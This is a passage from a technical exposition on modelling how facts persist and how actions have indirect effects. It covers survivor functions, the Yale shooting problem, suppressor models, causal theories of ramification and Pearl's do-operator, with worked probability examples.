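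The exponential form is convenient because it is *memoryless*. A truck that has waited three hours is as likely to leave in the next 15 minutes as one that has just arrived, so a program does not have to store arrival times. At each 15-minute step, it multiplies the probability that the truck is there by 0.95 and adds the probability that the truck arrived during the step. If the truck arrives in the first or second step, with probability 0.5 each, the probability that it is at the dock is 0.5 after 15 minutes, 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 = 0.975 after 30 minutes and 0.926 after 45 minutes.

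Some endings have a known cause, such as trucks leaving when the factory closes. A modeller can include this by multiplying the survivor function by the probability that closing time has not yet come. But Dean and Kanazawa (2013), in *Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, an older paper put online that year, warn that using both the decay and the explicit event tends to count the same effect twice. This happens if the 5% comes from records that include departures at closing time. The modeller should then estimate the rate only from departures that no event in the model explains.

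### Estimating the rates

Dean and Kanazawa's robot learns the rates by recording how long trucks stay. From n recorded stays, it could directly calculate a survivor function that is 1 up to the shortest stay and falls by 1/n at each departure. Their program instead assumes an exponential form and calculates λ from the average stay, which it treats as the half-life. This makes λ too low, because the half-life of an exponential is only 69% of its average. For trucks that wait 4 hours 52 minutes on average, the program gives a probability of 0.75 that a truck is still there after two hours, instead of 0.66.

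The program also ignores every truck that the robot loaded, since those trucks did not leave out of impatience. But the robot is more likely to reach a truck whose driver is patient, so the remaining records contain too many short stays. A better estimate of λ divides the number of unloaded departures by the total waiting time of all trucks, including the loaded ones. If 25 trucks wait 100 hours in total and 20 of them leave unloaded, λ is 20/100 = 0.2 per hour, close to the rate in the example.

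The rough method was good enough. Over 300 simulated days, a robot that learned its survivor functions loaded 79.2% of the trucks, compared with 79.6% for a robot that knew the true functions and 68.1% for one that served trucks in order of arrival.

Often nobody observes the moment when a fact ends. A robot that visits a room once a day learns only that a mug has moved since yesterday. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) estimates λ from such records, for robots that keep maps of the objects in a building. An interval of length d in which the object stayed contributes a factor of e^(−λd), and an interval in which it disappeared contributes 1 − e^(−λd). The estimate is the λ that maximises the product of these factors, with a small correction towards the average rate of all objects. Suppose a mug had moved on 5 of 20 daily visits. Without the correction, the product is e^(−15λ)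 × (1 − e^(−λ))⁵, which is largest when e^(−λ) = 0.75. The mug therefore stays in place for about 3.5 days on average.

For a new object, Canh and colleagues take the rate from recorded objects that look similar. They compared this with a hand-set table of lifetimes, from 1 day for a newspaper to 10 years for a sink. The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the map gave to what happened, so lower is better. In 120 simulated sequences of visits, the rates from records scored 0.265, the table 0.545, and a map that assumed nothing ever moves 2.470. But the rates do not transfer well to places with different habits. In a small set of real rooms where objects moved between nearly every pair of visits, a single rate for all objects beat their method, even after they re-estimated their method's rates from the other rooms.

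### Rates that change with time

An exponential survival curve falls fastest at the start, but few truck drivers leave in the first few minutes. Dean and Kanazawa found that this mismatch could make their planner choose badly between two similar waiting trucks. It would load the later arrival first, because that truck's probability of still being there had fallen less. Dean and Kanazawa added a *delay*, an initial period when the probability stays at 1, and set it so that about 5% of the recorded stays were shorter.

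A more flexible form is the Weibull survivor function:

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^k)

If k is 1, this is the exponential distribution. If k is above 1, the fact becomes more likely to end the longer it has lasted, and if k is below 1, less likely. Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026), in *PreSIST*, use this distribution to predict how long an object will stay when a robot sees it for the first time. They point out that the type of object is not enough to predict this, since a car at a traffic light will be gone within a minute and a parked one may stay for hours. In their system, a model that handles images and text describes the scene and the object, then estimates when a quarter and three quarters of such objects would have left. These two times determine τ and k.

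If the two times for a truck driver are three and six hours, k is about 2.3 and τ is about 5.2 hours. The probability that the truck is still there after two hours is then 0.89, compared with 0.73 for an exponential distribution with the same median.

Sharma (2025), in *Temporal Reasoning in AI Systems*, drops the smooth curve and uses a separate probability hⱼ for each period j, the probability that a fact ends in that period if it has lasted until then. The probability that it outlasts period k is

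(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

Without other information, the natural estimate of hⱼ is the fraction of cases still going at the start of period j that end during it. Professional cricketers, for instance, begin to retire in their mid-thirties, and nearly all have retired by 45. Sharma added such functions to Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, and tested it on 7,333 questions about whether someone belonged to a category, such as professors, at a given time. The proportion of correct answers rose from 39% to 58%.

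All these forms require a larger state in a two-step network. If a truck's chance of leaving depends on how long it has waited, the present state determines the probabilities of the next one only if it includes the waiting time. In steps of 15 minutes over an eight-hour day, that adds a variable with 32 values for every truck.

A fixed exponential rate also has the weakness that a mug that has not moved for months is as likely to move tomorrow as one that arrived yesterday. Canh and colleagues therefore treat the mug's daily probability of staying as unknown and update it from that mug's own history. If the initial estimate is 0.61, with the weight of 32 daily observations, then after 30 days in place the estimate is (0.61 × 32 + 30) / (32 + 30) ≈ 0.80. This improved the score in simulation only from 0.274 to 0.265, and it made no difference on records of real rooms, where many predictions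 came before the object had any history.

Survivor functions also cover only the first disappearance, but a car that leaves a parking space may return. *Perpetua* (2025) combines filters for disappearance with filters for reappearance. In a two-step network, the modeller allows for returns by adding a probability of becoming true to the row where the fact was false. If a car leaves with probability 0.05 per step and returns with probability 0.02 per step, the probability that it is there settles at 0.02 / (0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 0.29 instead of falling to zero.

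### A thousand facts at 0.99

For most facts a modeller has no records and must guess the probability that the fact persists through each step. A guess of 0.99 is too low for a large model, even for facts that hardly ever change. In a model with 1,000 independent facts, it makes an average of 10 change at every step with no cause. The probability that none changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. After 100 steps, each fact has only a 0.37 chance of having lasted. A planner that uses this model will avoid long plans, because in the model the effects of early steps are often lost before they are needed. To limit the chance of any spurious change over those 100 steps to 10%, each fact would need a persistence of about 0.999999 per step.

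Setting every persistence to 1 has the opposite problem, because no evidence can then show that an untouched fact has changed. If a perfectly reliable witness reports that the newspaper is gone, the report has probability 0 and Bayes' rule gives no answer. It is better to keep 1 for facts that only the modelled actions can change and to convert a rough lifetime into a persistence per step for the others. With one-hour steps, a fact that lasts about ten years has a persistence of 0.99999. Facts that a single event would change together, such as the positions of all the newspapers on a train, also need a shared parent, as the two glasses on the dropped tray did.

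### The Yale shooting problem

A tiny chance of spontaneous change also resolves the puzzle that for years counted against default rules for persistence. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Anyone would conclude that the person dies.

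Their axioms state that a gun is loaded after someone loads it, and that shooting a person with a loaded gun kills them. A general rule adds that a fact persists through an event unless it is "abnormal" with respect to that event. Being alive is abnormal with respect to a shot from a loaded gun. The axioms list no effects of waiting. To get persistence by default, the logic minimises abnormality, accepting a history only if no other history has a proper subset of its abnormalities.

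Two histories pass this test:

| History | After loading | After waiting | After the shot | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ends the person's life |
| Unwanted | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | The wait unloads the gun |

Each history has exactly one abnormality, and the two abnormalities differ, so neither history is preferred to the other. The unwanted history comes from reasoning backwards. If we assume that the person survives the shot as normal, then the gun was not loaded, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. A conclusion must hold in both histories, so all we can conclude about the end is that the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result in three logics, including Reiter's.

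Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This rules out the unwanted history, because in it the gun becomes unloaded before the shot. But Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Kautz developed a logic with this preference in *The Logic of Persistence* and gave a counterexample to it. He parks his car in the morning and later finds it gone. The preference implies that the car vanished at the last possible moment, although a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after he parked. If the rate of theft is small and constant, the theft is almost equally likely to have happened at any moment between when he parked and when he found the car gone.

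A successor state axiom also gives the expected answer, because it lists everything that can unload a gun and waiting is not on the list. But under this axiom the gun is certain to stay loaded, even after years of waiting.

### The shooting in probabilities

Suppose that a loaded gun stays loaded through the wait with probability 0.99, and that a shot from a loaded gun kills with probability 0.95. Loading always works, and a shot from an unloaded gun never kills. There are three possible histories:

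| History | Probability |
|---|---|
| The gun stays loaded and the victim dies | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 |
| The gun stays loaded and the victim survives | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 |
| The gun becomes unloaded and the victim survives | 0.01 |

The victim dies with probability 0.94. The two changes are no longer tied, because a shot from a loaded gun normally kills and a gun rarely unloads itself. The table for "loaded" depends only on what happened earlier, so the coming shot cannot make it more likely that the gun was unloaded.

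Learning that the victim survived raises the probability that the gun was unloaded from 0.01 to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.17, where 0.0495 is the probability that the gun stayed loaded but failed to kill. This backward reasoning led to the wrong conclusion in the logic, but here it is legitimate and has the right weight. Most victims who survive do so because a loaded gun fails to kill them, which happens more often than a gun unloading itself.

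The length of the wait matters too. After 100 such waits, the gun is still loaded with probability 0.37, so the victim dies with probability 0.35. If the victim survives, the probability that the gun was unloaded is 0.97. These figures fit Hanks and McDermott's remark about the gun left for years, provided that 0.99 is a realistic probability of the gun staying loaded through a step of that length.

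### An engine that has just failed

Setting a persistence for each fact in the model is still not enough when an action fails for a reason that lasts. In their 1994 paper *Action Networks*, Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013) give the example of a car engine that starts with probability 0.9 when someone turns the key. The network has one arrow to the engine from the key and another from the engine's earlier state. Suppose the driver turns the key ten times and the engine fails each time. The network still gives a probability of 0.9 that it starts on the eleventh attempt, because after ten failures it records only that the engine is not running, which was already true before the first.

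Adding a known cause, such as a flat battery, does not remove the problem. If the driver checked the battery every time and found it charged, the network would again give the same probability after ten more failures as at the start.

Another approach adds a persistent hidden variable for the mechanism that connects the key to the engine. Repeated failures to start then show that the mechanism is probably broken. But if the hidden variable replaces the arrow from the engine's earlier state, the engine does not keep running after it starts, because whether it runs at one moment no longer depends on whether the driver turned the key the moment before.

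Darwiche and Goldszmidt's solution, the *suppressor model*, keeps both. A *suppressor* is a hidden variable that stands for everything that could stop a cause from having its effect, such as a banana in the tailpipe. When a suppressor is active, turning the key has no influence and the engine stays as it was:

| Key turned | Suppressor | Running before | Running after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Inactive | Yes or no | Yes |
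| Yes | Active | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Active | No | No |
| No | Active or inactive | Yes | Yes |
| No | Active or inactive | No | No |

The table is deterministic. The uncertainty lies in whether the suppressor is active and whether the engine's earlier state and the suppressor persist. The modeller can separately set how common suppressors are, how long they last, and how likely the engine is to stop by itself.

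Darwiche and Goldszmidt use ranks of surprise instead of probabilities. A rank of 0 means that something is not surprising, and each further rank makes it less likely by some large, unspecified factor. In their example, the engine failing to start when someone turns the key has rank 2, and so does an active suppressor becoming inactive. A single failure therefore implies that a suppressor is active, so a start on the next attempt has rank 2, and more failures do not change this. They also ran the Yale shooting through their program. Given that the victim was alive after the shot, the program inferred that the gun had been unloaded beforehand, but not when.

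### Working out a lasting fault

Probabilities also show how quickly the evidence accumulates. Suppose an engine has a lasting fault with probability 0.1, in which case it never starts. A sound engine starts with probability 0.95 at each attempt. The first attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If it fails, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

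The next attempt succeeds only if the engine is sound, so its probability is 0.31 × 0.95 ≈ 0.29.

| Failures so far | Probability of a fault | Probability that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A network without the hidden fault would give 0.855 in every row. This error matters most for plans that involve repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, a driver who tried up to three times would start the car with probability 1 − 0.145³ ≈ 0.997. With the lasting fault, the probability is only 0.90, because one engine in ten never starts. A planner that lacks the hidden variable will therefore rely on repeated attempts when it should arrange another car.

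The fault needs its own persistence. If it clears up between attempts with probability 0.1, as when a flooded engine dries out, the chance of starting after one failure is 0.36 instead of 0.29. After many failures the chance settles at 0.10 instead of falling to zero. For parts that break, *Modeling Failure Priors and Persistence in Model-Based Diagnosis* (2013) derives an exponential persistence from a reliability model of how the parts fail. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013) assumes that hidden causes do not change during a repair. Its networks contain copies of the machine before and after the repair, which share the hidden variables that determine how each part responds to its causes. Under this assumption, if a mechanic changes the battery of a car that would not start, any hidden fault elsewhere is still there afterwards.

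Detecting a lasting fault requires second attempts on the same engines, because a first-attempt success rate of 85.5% could come from a mixture of sound and faulty engines or from a single unreliable kind. Of 1,000 engines with the probabilities above, about 855 start at the first attempt, and about 43 of the remaining 145 start at the second. If the attempts were independent, about 124 of the 145 would start at the second. If faults neither appear nor clear up between the attempts, the two counts also determine the model's probabilities. The probability that a sound engine fails to start is 43/855 ≈ 0.05, so a sound engine starts with probability 0.95, and the proportion of sound engines is 0.855 / 0.95 = 0.9.

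## Adding indirect effects

A model can have correct direct effects and sensible persistence for every other fact and still predict impossible states, such as a shut suitcase with both locks open. Adding a *domain constraint*, a formula that every possible state must satisfy, makes the model reject these states. But Lin argued, in the paper that introduced the suitcase example, that domain constraints are too weak to specify indirect effects.

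### The lock that snaps shut

Suppose lock 2 is open, lock 1 is closed and the case is shut, and someone opens lock 1. As in the imaging example, two outcomes satisfy the spring's constraint with equally few changes. Either the case opens or lock 2 closes. A model with only the constraint therefore allows opening one lock to close the other.

The constraint fails here because it has no direction. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, uses a lamp that is on exactly when two switches are both closed. In every state, then, if the first switch is closed and the lamp is off, the second switch is open. Someone who can see only the lamp and the first switch can use this to infer the position of the second, but it gives no reason to expect that closing the first switch will open the second.

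Lifschitz, in *From C-Believed Propositions to the Causal Calculator*, traces the distinction to a 1988 paper by Pearl. Rain makes grass wet, and wet grass suggests that the sprinkler is on. Each rule is reasonable, but a program that chains them concludes from the rain that the sprinkler is on. Pearl labelled each conclusion causal or evidential, according to the rule that produced it, and did not let causal conclusions trigger evidential rules.

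### Giving the constraint a direction

Lin built the direction into the logic with a new predicate. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, left unspecified, causes fact p to have the value v in situation s. Actions can be causes, as when loading a gun causes it to be loaded, and so can facts. The suitcase's spring becomes:

up(L1, s) ∧ up(L2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

The logic then assumes as few causes as the axioms allow. No axiom gives a cause for a lock to close, so lock 2 stays open and the case has to open.

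*A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) turned the same idea into a test for any proposed next state. The test combines the unchanged facts with the direct effects and checks whether the causal rules produce exactly the rest of the state. If the case opens in the proposed state, the unchanged fact is that lock 2 is open and the direct effect is that lock 1 is open. The spring's rule then produces the open case, so the state passes. If lock 2 closes instead, the unchanged fact is that the case is shut, and no rule produces a closed lock 2, so the state fails.

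Modellers can also keep using successor state axioms. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2011) describes a program that generates them from direct effects and causal rules. Its motivating example is a C program in which several pointers refer to one memory location. Listing what happens to every pointer when one value changes is impractical, but stating the general principle that pointers to the same location have the same value is easy.

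The generated axioms extend Reiter's form with the causal rules, which can make a fact true or false depending on the other facts *after* the action. For a turn of lock 1 that always works, this gives:

open after ↔ (lock 1 open after ∧ lock 2 open after) ∨ open before

Lock 1 is certainly open after the turn, and lock 2 is unchanged, so the formula reduces to "the case is open afterwards if and only if lock 2 was open or the case was already open". The program has derived the indirect effect and written it as an ordinary effect. If the modeller adds a new way of opening a lock, such as picking it, the program derives its effect on the case from the same rule.

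### Repairing the state step by step

Thielscher's method first computes the direct effects, which may produce a state that violates the constraints. It then applies *causal relationships*, such as "closing switch 1 causes the lamp to go on if switch 2 is closed", one at a time until the state satisfies every constraint.

The method also has to keep a record of the changes so far. Suppose a spring links two switches so that they cannot both be closed. If someone closes one switch while the other is closed, the one already closed should pop open. The intermediate state, with both closed, is the same whichever switch was closed first, so the state alone does not determine which one should open. A causal relationship therefore applies only if its cause is in the record.

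A program can generate the causal relationships from the constraint and the modeller's list of which facts can directly influence which others. The lamp's constraint allows ten possible repairs, including the unwanted one in which switch 2 opens because switch 1 has closed and the lamp is off. Here the list contains only each switch's influence on the lamp, and the program keeps the four repairs that agree with it. Listing causal relationships takes much less writing than putting every indirect effect into the actions. If one switch controls ten lamps, each with a second switch of its own, fully describing a flip of the shared switch takes 2,048 separate laws, while there are only 40 causal relationships.

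Some earlier methods sorted facts into those that resist change, such as switch positions, and those that change readily, such as whether a lamp is lit. Thielscher's counterexample adds a relay that opens switch 2 when switches 1 and 3 are both closed. The relay controls switch 2, which controls the lamp, so switch 2 fits neither class. If it is put in the first class, closing switch 3 has two equally good outcomes, and in one of them switch 1 opens for no reason. A list of direct influences avoids this problem because switch 2 can be a cause in one pair and an effect in another.

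The same list separates indirect effects from impossible actions. Suppose only living turkeys walk, and being alive can influence walking but not the other way round. Shooting a walking turkey then kills it and, indirectly, stops it walking. Enticing a dead turkey to walk breaks the same constraint, but no causal relationship can repair the state, so under this method the action cannot succeed. If walking could also influence being alive, enticing the turkey might bring it back to life.

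These logics have trouble with actions like turning the suitcase's unreliable lock. In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, Herzig and Varzinczak found that the main causal approaches they examined all fail when an action has both uncertain and indirect effects. A two-step network can represent both together, but the snapping-lock problem returns if the modeller adds the constraint in the wrong way.

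### The same error in probabilities

Start again with lock 2 open, lock 1 closed and the case shut. Turning lock 1 opens it with probability 0.9, and every other fact persists with probability 0.99. If the three facts have separate tables, the network multiplies their probabilities. For example, the probability that lock 1 opens, lock 2 stays open and the case stays shut is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.882. The spring makes this state impossible, along with three much less probable ones. The four possible states are:

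| State after the turn | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both locks open, case open | 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 | 0.00891 |
| Lock 1 open, lock 2 closed, case shut | 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00891 |
| Lock 1 closed, lock 2 open, case shut | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.99 | 0.09801 |
| Both locks closed, case shut | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |

Discarding the impossible states and rescaling the others to sum to 1 enforces the constraint but distorts the probability that the turn fails. The four remaining probabilities sum to 0.11682, so each is divided by that number. The case is then open with probability 0.00891 / 0.11682 ≈ 0.076, and lock 2 has snapped shut while lock 1 opened with the same probability. The probability that the turn failed rises from the 0.1 the modeller entered to (0.09801 + 0.00099) / 0.11682 ≈ 0.85.

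Rescaling treats the constraint as evidence about what happened. If the turn worked and lock 2 stayed open, the case must have opened, and the case's own table gives that a probability of only 0.01. A failed turn has probability 0.1 and doesn't require the case to open, so it becomes the more likely explanation. The error gets worse as persistence becomes more reliable. Raising the persistence probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the probability that the turn failed to 0.98. If the turn could never fail, the open case and the snapped lock would each have probability of about 0.5, which is the tie from the logical puzzle.

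When the network has same-time arrows from the two locks to the case, we sample the locks first and then determine the case's state from theirs. The probability that both locks are open is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the case is open in exactly those states. Lock 1 is open and lock 2 closed with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The turn fails with probability 0.1, as the modeller specified, because adding a table for the case cannot change the probabilities of its parents.

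Rescaling hides the conflict because its output contains only possible states. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* requires the system to detect contradictions between an action's effects and the constraints, and not silently repair them. Here the discarded probability, 0.883, was the warning, and a program that rescales should at least report it.

### An environment model

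The suitcase example needs only one table with same-time arrows, but a larger model needs a systematic way to add same-time arrows to every action. Ron Davidson and Michael Fehling propose one in *A Structured, Probabilistic Representation of Action*. In their example, a robot tries to take an object from an office building unnoticed. The building's alarm has light, sound and motion sensors, and a guard may discover the robot if the alarm goes off.

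The *action model* for picking up the object contains only direct effects, so it leaves out the alarm and the guard. The object's final position depends on its initial position, size and weight. It may be too heavy to move, fall, or reach the robot's loading bay. The sound sensor's state depends on its earlier state and on the object's final position, because a falling object makes a noise. The pickup can also trip the motion sensor.

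Indirect effects belong to the *environment model*, which holds the relationships that are true in every state, regardless of anyone's actions. The alarm is on exactly when at least one sensor is on, and whether the guard discovers the robot depends on the alarm. The environment model doesn't specify probabilities for the object's location or the three sensors, so Davidson and Fehling call these facts *free*. They call the facts whose probabilities it does specify *bound*.

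To predict the state after the pickup, a program starts with the network for the present state and adds new copies of the direct effects: the location, the sound sensor and the motion sensor. It then follows the arrows of the environment model forwards and makes new copies of everything they lead to, namely the alarm and the guard. Each of these copies takes its table from the environment model and its parents from the most recent copies. The new alarm therefore depends on the new sound and motion sensors and on the old light sensor, which the pickup did not affect. Size and weight need no new copies.

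Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the sensors are off and the object falls with probability 0.1. The sound sensor trips with probability 0.9 if the object falls and 0.05 if it does not, so its overall probability of tripping is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. If the motion sensor trips independently with probability 0.2, the alarm goes off with probability 1 − 0.865 × 0.8 = 0.308. If the guard discovers the robot with probability 0.7 when the alarm is on and 0.1 when it is off, the probability of discovery is 0.308 × 0.7 + 0.692 × 0.1 ≈ 0.28. The modeller can calculate this without having written a rule that picking something up can attract a guard.

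Davidson and Fehling's first version had no environment model. It predicted an action's indirect effects by following the arrows in the network for the present state. After one pickup, that network contains an arrow from the object's location to the sound sensor, because the object might have fallen. If the robot then moved the object silently, the program would still predict an effect on the sound sensor, even though the arrow reflected only possible noise from the pickup. The predictions also depended on the direction of the arrows, and an arrow can be reversed with Bayes' rule without changing the probabilities of the present state.

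They prove that if the present state agrees with the environment model, the predicted state does too, provided actions directly affect only free facts. But they point out that the faulty first version also produces states that agree with the model. So does rescaling, which never leaves the suitcase in an impossible state. A modeller should therefore also check that each free fact, here each lock, has the probability given by its own table and the action.

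### Overriding a fact's own persistence

A program that adds persistence automatically will keep the case shut even when both locks are open, unless the modeller provides a table for it. Boutilier and Goldszmidt identify this as the ramification problem for networks. They want the modeller to state a constraint once, independently of any action, and a program to add it to each action's network so that automatic persistence takes account of it. Their example is a briefcase whose contents are always where the briefcase is, whether someone moves, drops or throws it.

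For the suitcase, the modeller can give the program a partial table in which the case is open if both locks are open after the action. With persistence filled in for the other rows, this is the same as Lin's axiom for the turn. It describes a spring that opens the case but doesn't shut it, so an open case stays open if someone closes a lock again. If the case is open *exactly* when both locks are, the modeller must also set the remaining rows to 0, because default persistence is wrong there as well. If those rows gave a shut case a 0.01 chance of opening by itself, the probability of an open case with a closed lock after turning lock 1 would be 0.109 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001.

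Persistence can also preserve facts that an action has made false. If a logical model has a separate true-or-false fact for each place, a package that a truck carries from the depot to the port ends up at the port but, by inertia, also remains at the depot. Lin's rules for blocks avoid this by adding that a block on one block is not on any other. A network with a single location variable for the package does not need such a rule.

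A more awkward conflict occurs when an action directly changes something that is also an indirect effect. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) discusses someone who holds the suitcase closed against its loaded spring, an action whose whole effect is to keep something as it is. The case is shut according to the action's description but open according to the spring's table. Davidson and Fehling first give the action priority, but they call this choice arbitrary and conclude that such a conflict is a sign of poor modelling. If wet grass depends on rain in the environment model and the modeller wants to add the action of turning on a sprinkler, the sprinkler should become another parent of the grass. Likewise, "someone is holding the case shut" should become a parent of the case. The model then also predicts that the case will open when the person lets go, because letting go changes a parent of the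 case while both locks are still open.

With this remedy, the modeller must foresee every way of interfering with a bound fact. The alternative, Pearl's approach, is to let the action replace the fact's table.

### Loops and brief events

A Bayesian network cannot contain a cycle, but indirect effects sometimes run both ways. Closing either of the two spring-linked switches opens the other, so a network covering both actions would need same-time arrows in both directions. Using a separate network for each action avoids the cycle, since each network needs only one of the arrows. Another solution is to replace the two facts with one variable that has three values: neither switch closed, the first closed, or the second closed. The network then cannot represent the impossible state in which both are closed.

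The logical methods place fewer restrictions on cyclic influences. Thielscher gives a case with two parallel switches, either of which turns on a lamp, and an action "turn on the light" that does not specify a switch. The influences run from the switches to the lamp and back, yet the repairs stop after one step, with one switch or the other on. Lin and Soutchanski (2011) show in *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited* that a program can sometimes compile causal rules with such cycles into successor state axioms. A probabilistic model of Thielscher's action would also need the probability of using each switch.

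A network can also miss events that begin and end within a single step. Thielscher adds a light detector to the circuit with the relay. Switches 2 and 3 are closed, and someone closes switch 1. This completes the lamp's circuit but also activates the relay, which pulls switch 2 open. The lamp may flash before the relay acts, and the detector stays on once it detects light. The detector can end up on or off, depending on the order in which the causal relationships are applied. In a two-step network, the lamp is off after the step, so a detector that depends on the lamp's final state never registers the flash. The modeller has to add a variable for whether the lamp flashed, or use shorter steps.

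Thielscher suggests that one step should cover everything that happens until someone has a chance to act again. By this rule, the relay's effect on switch 2 belongs to the same step as the flip. If someone knocks over a chair and could still catch it, the fall needs its own step before the chair hits the television.

### A case that opens and shuts by itself

Same-time arrows cause a further problem when the link is itself uncertain. Suppose the spring is worn, and the modeller writes that the case is open with probability 0.95 if both locks are open. A network that recomputes every fact redraws the state of the case at each step. An open case then falls shut with probability 0.05 while someone paints the wall, and it stays open for ten further steps with probability only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A jammed case opens by itself at the next step with probability 0.95. Records of how often the case is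 open at any one moment would not reveal the error, because that probability is 0.95 at every step.

Davidson and Fehling's method reduces the flicker. Painting a wall does not affect the locks, so the program leaves the case alone. But if someone turns lock 2 again when it is already open, the program recomputes the case even though the lock has not changed, because the lock is a direct effect of the turn.

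The remedy depends on what the 0.95 refers to. In *Ramifications and sufficient causes*, a published debate from 1998, Grünwald objected to Lin's rule on related grounds. He asked whether the case is open because the locks are up, or only because someone *put* them up. Lifschitz defended Lin with the philosopher John Searle's example that gravity explains the pressure of a table on a rug, although gravity is not an event. Erik Sandewall saw no reason to use one formalism for both kinds of causation. The choice between them matters for the suitcase only if the spring is worn and doesn't always work.

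If the spring has one chance each time the locks come open, the table should use the 0.95 only when both locks are open now and at least one was closed before. If both were already open, the case keeps its old value. If the spring is instead either sound or broken, the modeller should add a lasting hidden variable for its condition, which is sound with probability 0.95, and let it determine whether the case opens when both locks are open. In both models, the case opens with probability 0.95 the first time both locks are open, then stays as it is while they remain open. But if the case jams and someone closes lock 1 and opens it again, the case opens with probability 0.95 in the first model and 0 in the second.

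## Treating an action as an intervention on one mechanism

Someone who holds the suitcase shut against its spring overrides whatever normally determines whether it is open. Pearl models every action this way. His models have one *mechanism* for each variable, which is the rule or probability table that determines the variable's value or distribution from its parents. An elementary action overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged.

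Pearl names each action by the condition it enforces. He writes do(X = x), or do(x) for short, for an *intervention* that sets the variable X to the value x from outside. Picking lock 1 and prying it open are the same intervention, do(lock 1 open), as long as neither does anything else. The modeller specifies which variable the action sets, and the remaining mechanisms determine the values of the other variables.

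### Replacing one table

Pearl treats each variable as a function of its parents and a random disturbance:

xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of xᵢ, εᵢ)

The disturbances ε are independent of one another, and each function stays the same unless something specifically alters it. Averaging a variable's function over its disturbance gives the variable's ordinary probability table.

To represent an intervention on X, he gives X one more parent, F, whose value is either "idle" or do(x′):

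| Value of F | Probability that X = x |
|---|---|
| Idle | As in the original table, given X's other parents |
| do(x′) | 1 if x = x′ and 0 otherwise, whatever the other parents are |

A program predicts the effect of the action by conditioning on F = do(x′). Bayes' rule therefore works for actions, provided the evidence is that someone set X to x′ and not merely that X has that value. An unreliable action can be represented by a probability distribution over F. For the suitcase lock, F is do(open) with probability 0.9 and idle with probability 0.1.

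Conditioning on F gives the *truncated product*:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xᵢ = x′)) = Π P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ), over all j ≠ i, if xᵢ = x′, and 0 otherwise

Here x₁, …, xₙ are the values of all the variables in a state, and the action sets the variable Xᵢ to x′. The product Π is the usual one for a Bayesian network, except that it omits the table for Xᵢ. That table describes how Xᵢ normally depends on its parents, and the intervention removes that dependence.

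Removing the factor has the same effect on the graph as deleting the arrows into Xᵢ. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this correspondence for models with deterministic mechanisms. The graph alone is not enough to predict the action's effects, because it is the same whether the action sets Xᵢ to 0 or to 1.

### Seeing and forcing a low reading

Suppose a storm is coming with probability 0.2. The barometer reads low with probability 0.9 if a storm is coming and 0.1 if not. The network has one arrow, from the storm to the reading.

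| State | Before | After seeing a low reading | After forcing a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, reading low | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Storm, reading not low | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| No storm, reading low | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| No storm, reading not low | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees a low reading rules out the two states with a high reading and divides the probabilities of the other two by their sum, 0.26, so the probability of a storm rises to 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69. If someone instead forces the needle down, the truncated product drops the reading's probability table and keeps the storm's, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.2. As in imaging, the probability of each excluded state moves to the state with the same weather, but here the graph determines which state is closest.

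A network with the arrow reversed, from the reading to the storm, can represent the same four probabilities. It gives a low reading a probability of 0.26, and a storm a probability of 0.69 after a low reading and 0.027 otherwise. Both networks give the same probability of a storm when someone sees the reading. But if someone forces a low reading in the reversed network, the storm's table stays in place, so the probability of a storm rises to 0.69. A modeller who only wants to describe observations can use either arrow, but predicting actions requires the arrow from cause to effect.

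### Why only descendants can change

The *descendants* of a variable are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards. The truncated product implies that an intervention can affect only the descendants of the variable it sets.

Suppose the example also includes a harbour master, who raises a flag with probability 0.95 when the reading is low. With the reading forced low, the probability of any combination of storm and flag is P(storm) × P(flag | low). Summing over whether the flag is up gives the probability of a storm alone. The two flag probabilities, 0.95 and 0.05, add up to 1, so the result is P(storm), the same as before the action.

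The general argument repeats this step until no descendants of X remain, each time choosing a descendant with no children left in the product. That variable appears only in its own table, whose entries sum to 1 for each setting of its parents, so summing over its values removes the table. The remaining tables belong to non-descendants of X, none of which has X or a descendant of X as a parent, so X does not appear in the remaining product. The same steps applied to the original network leave the same product.

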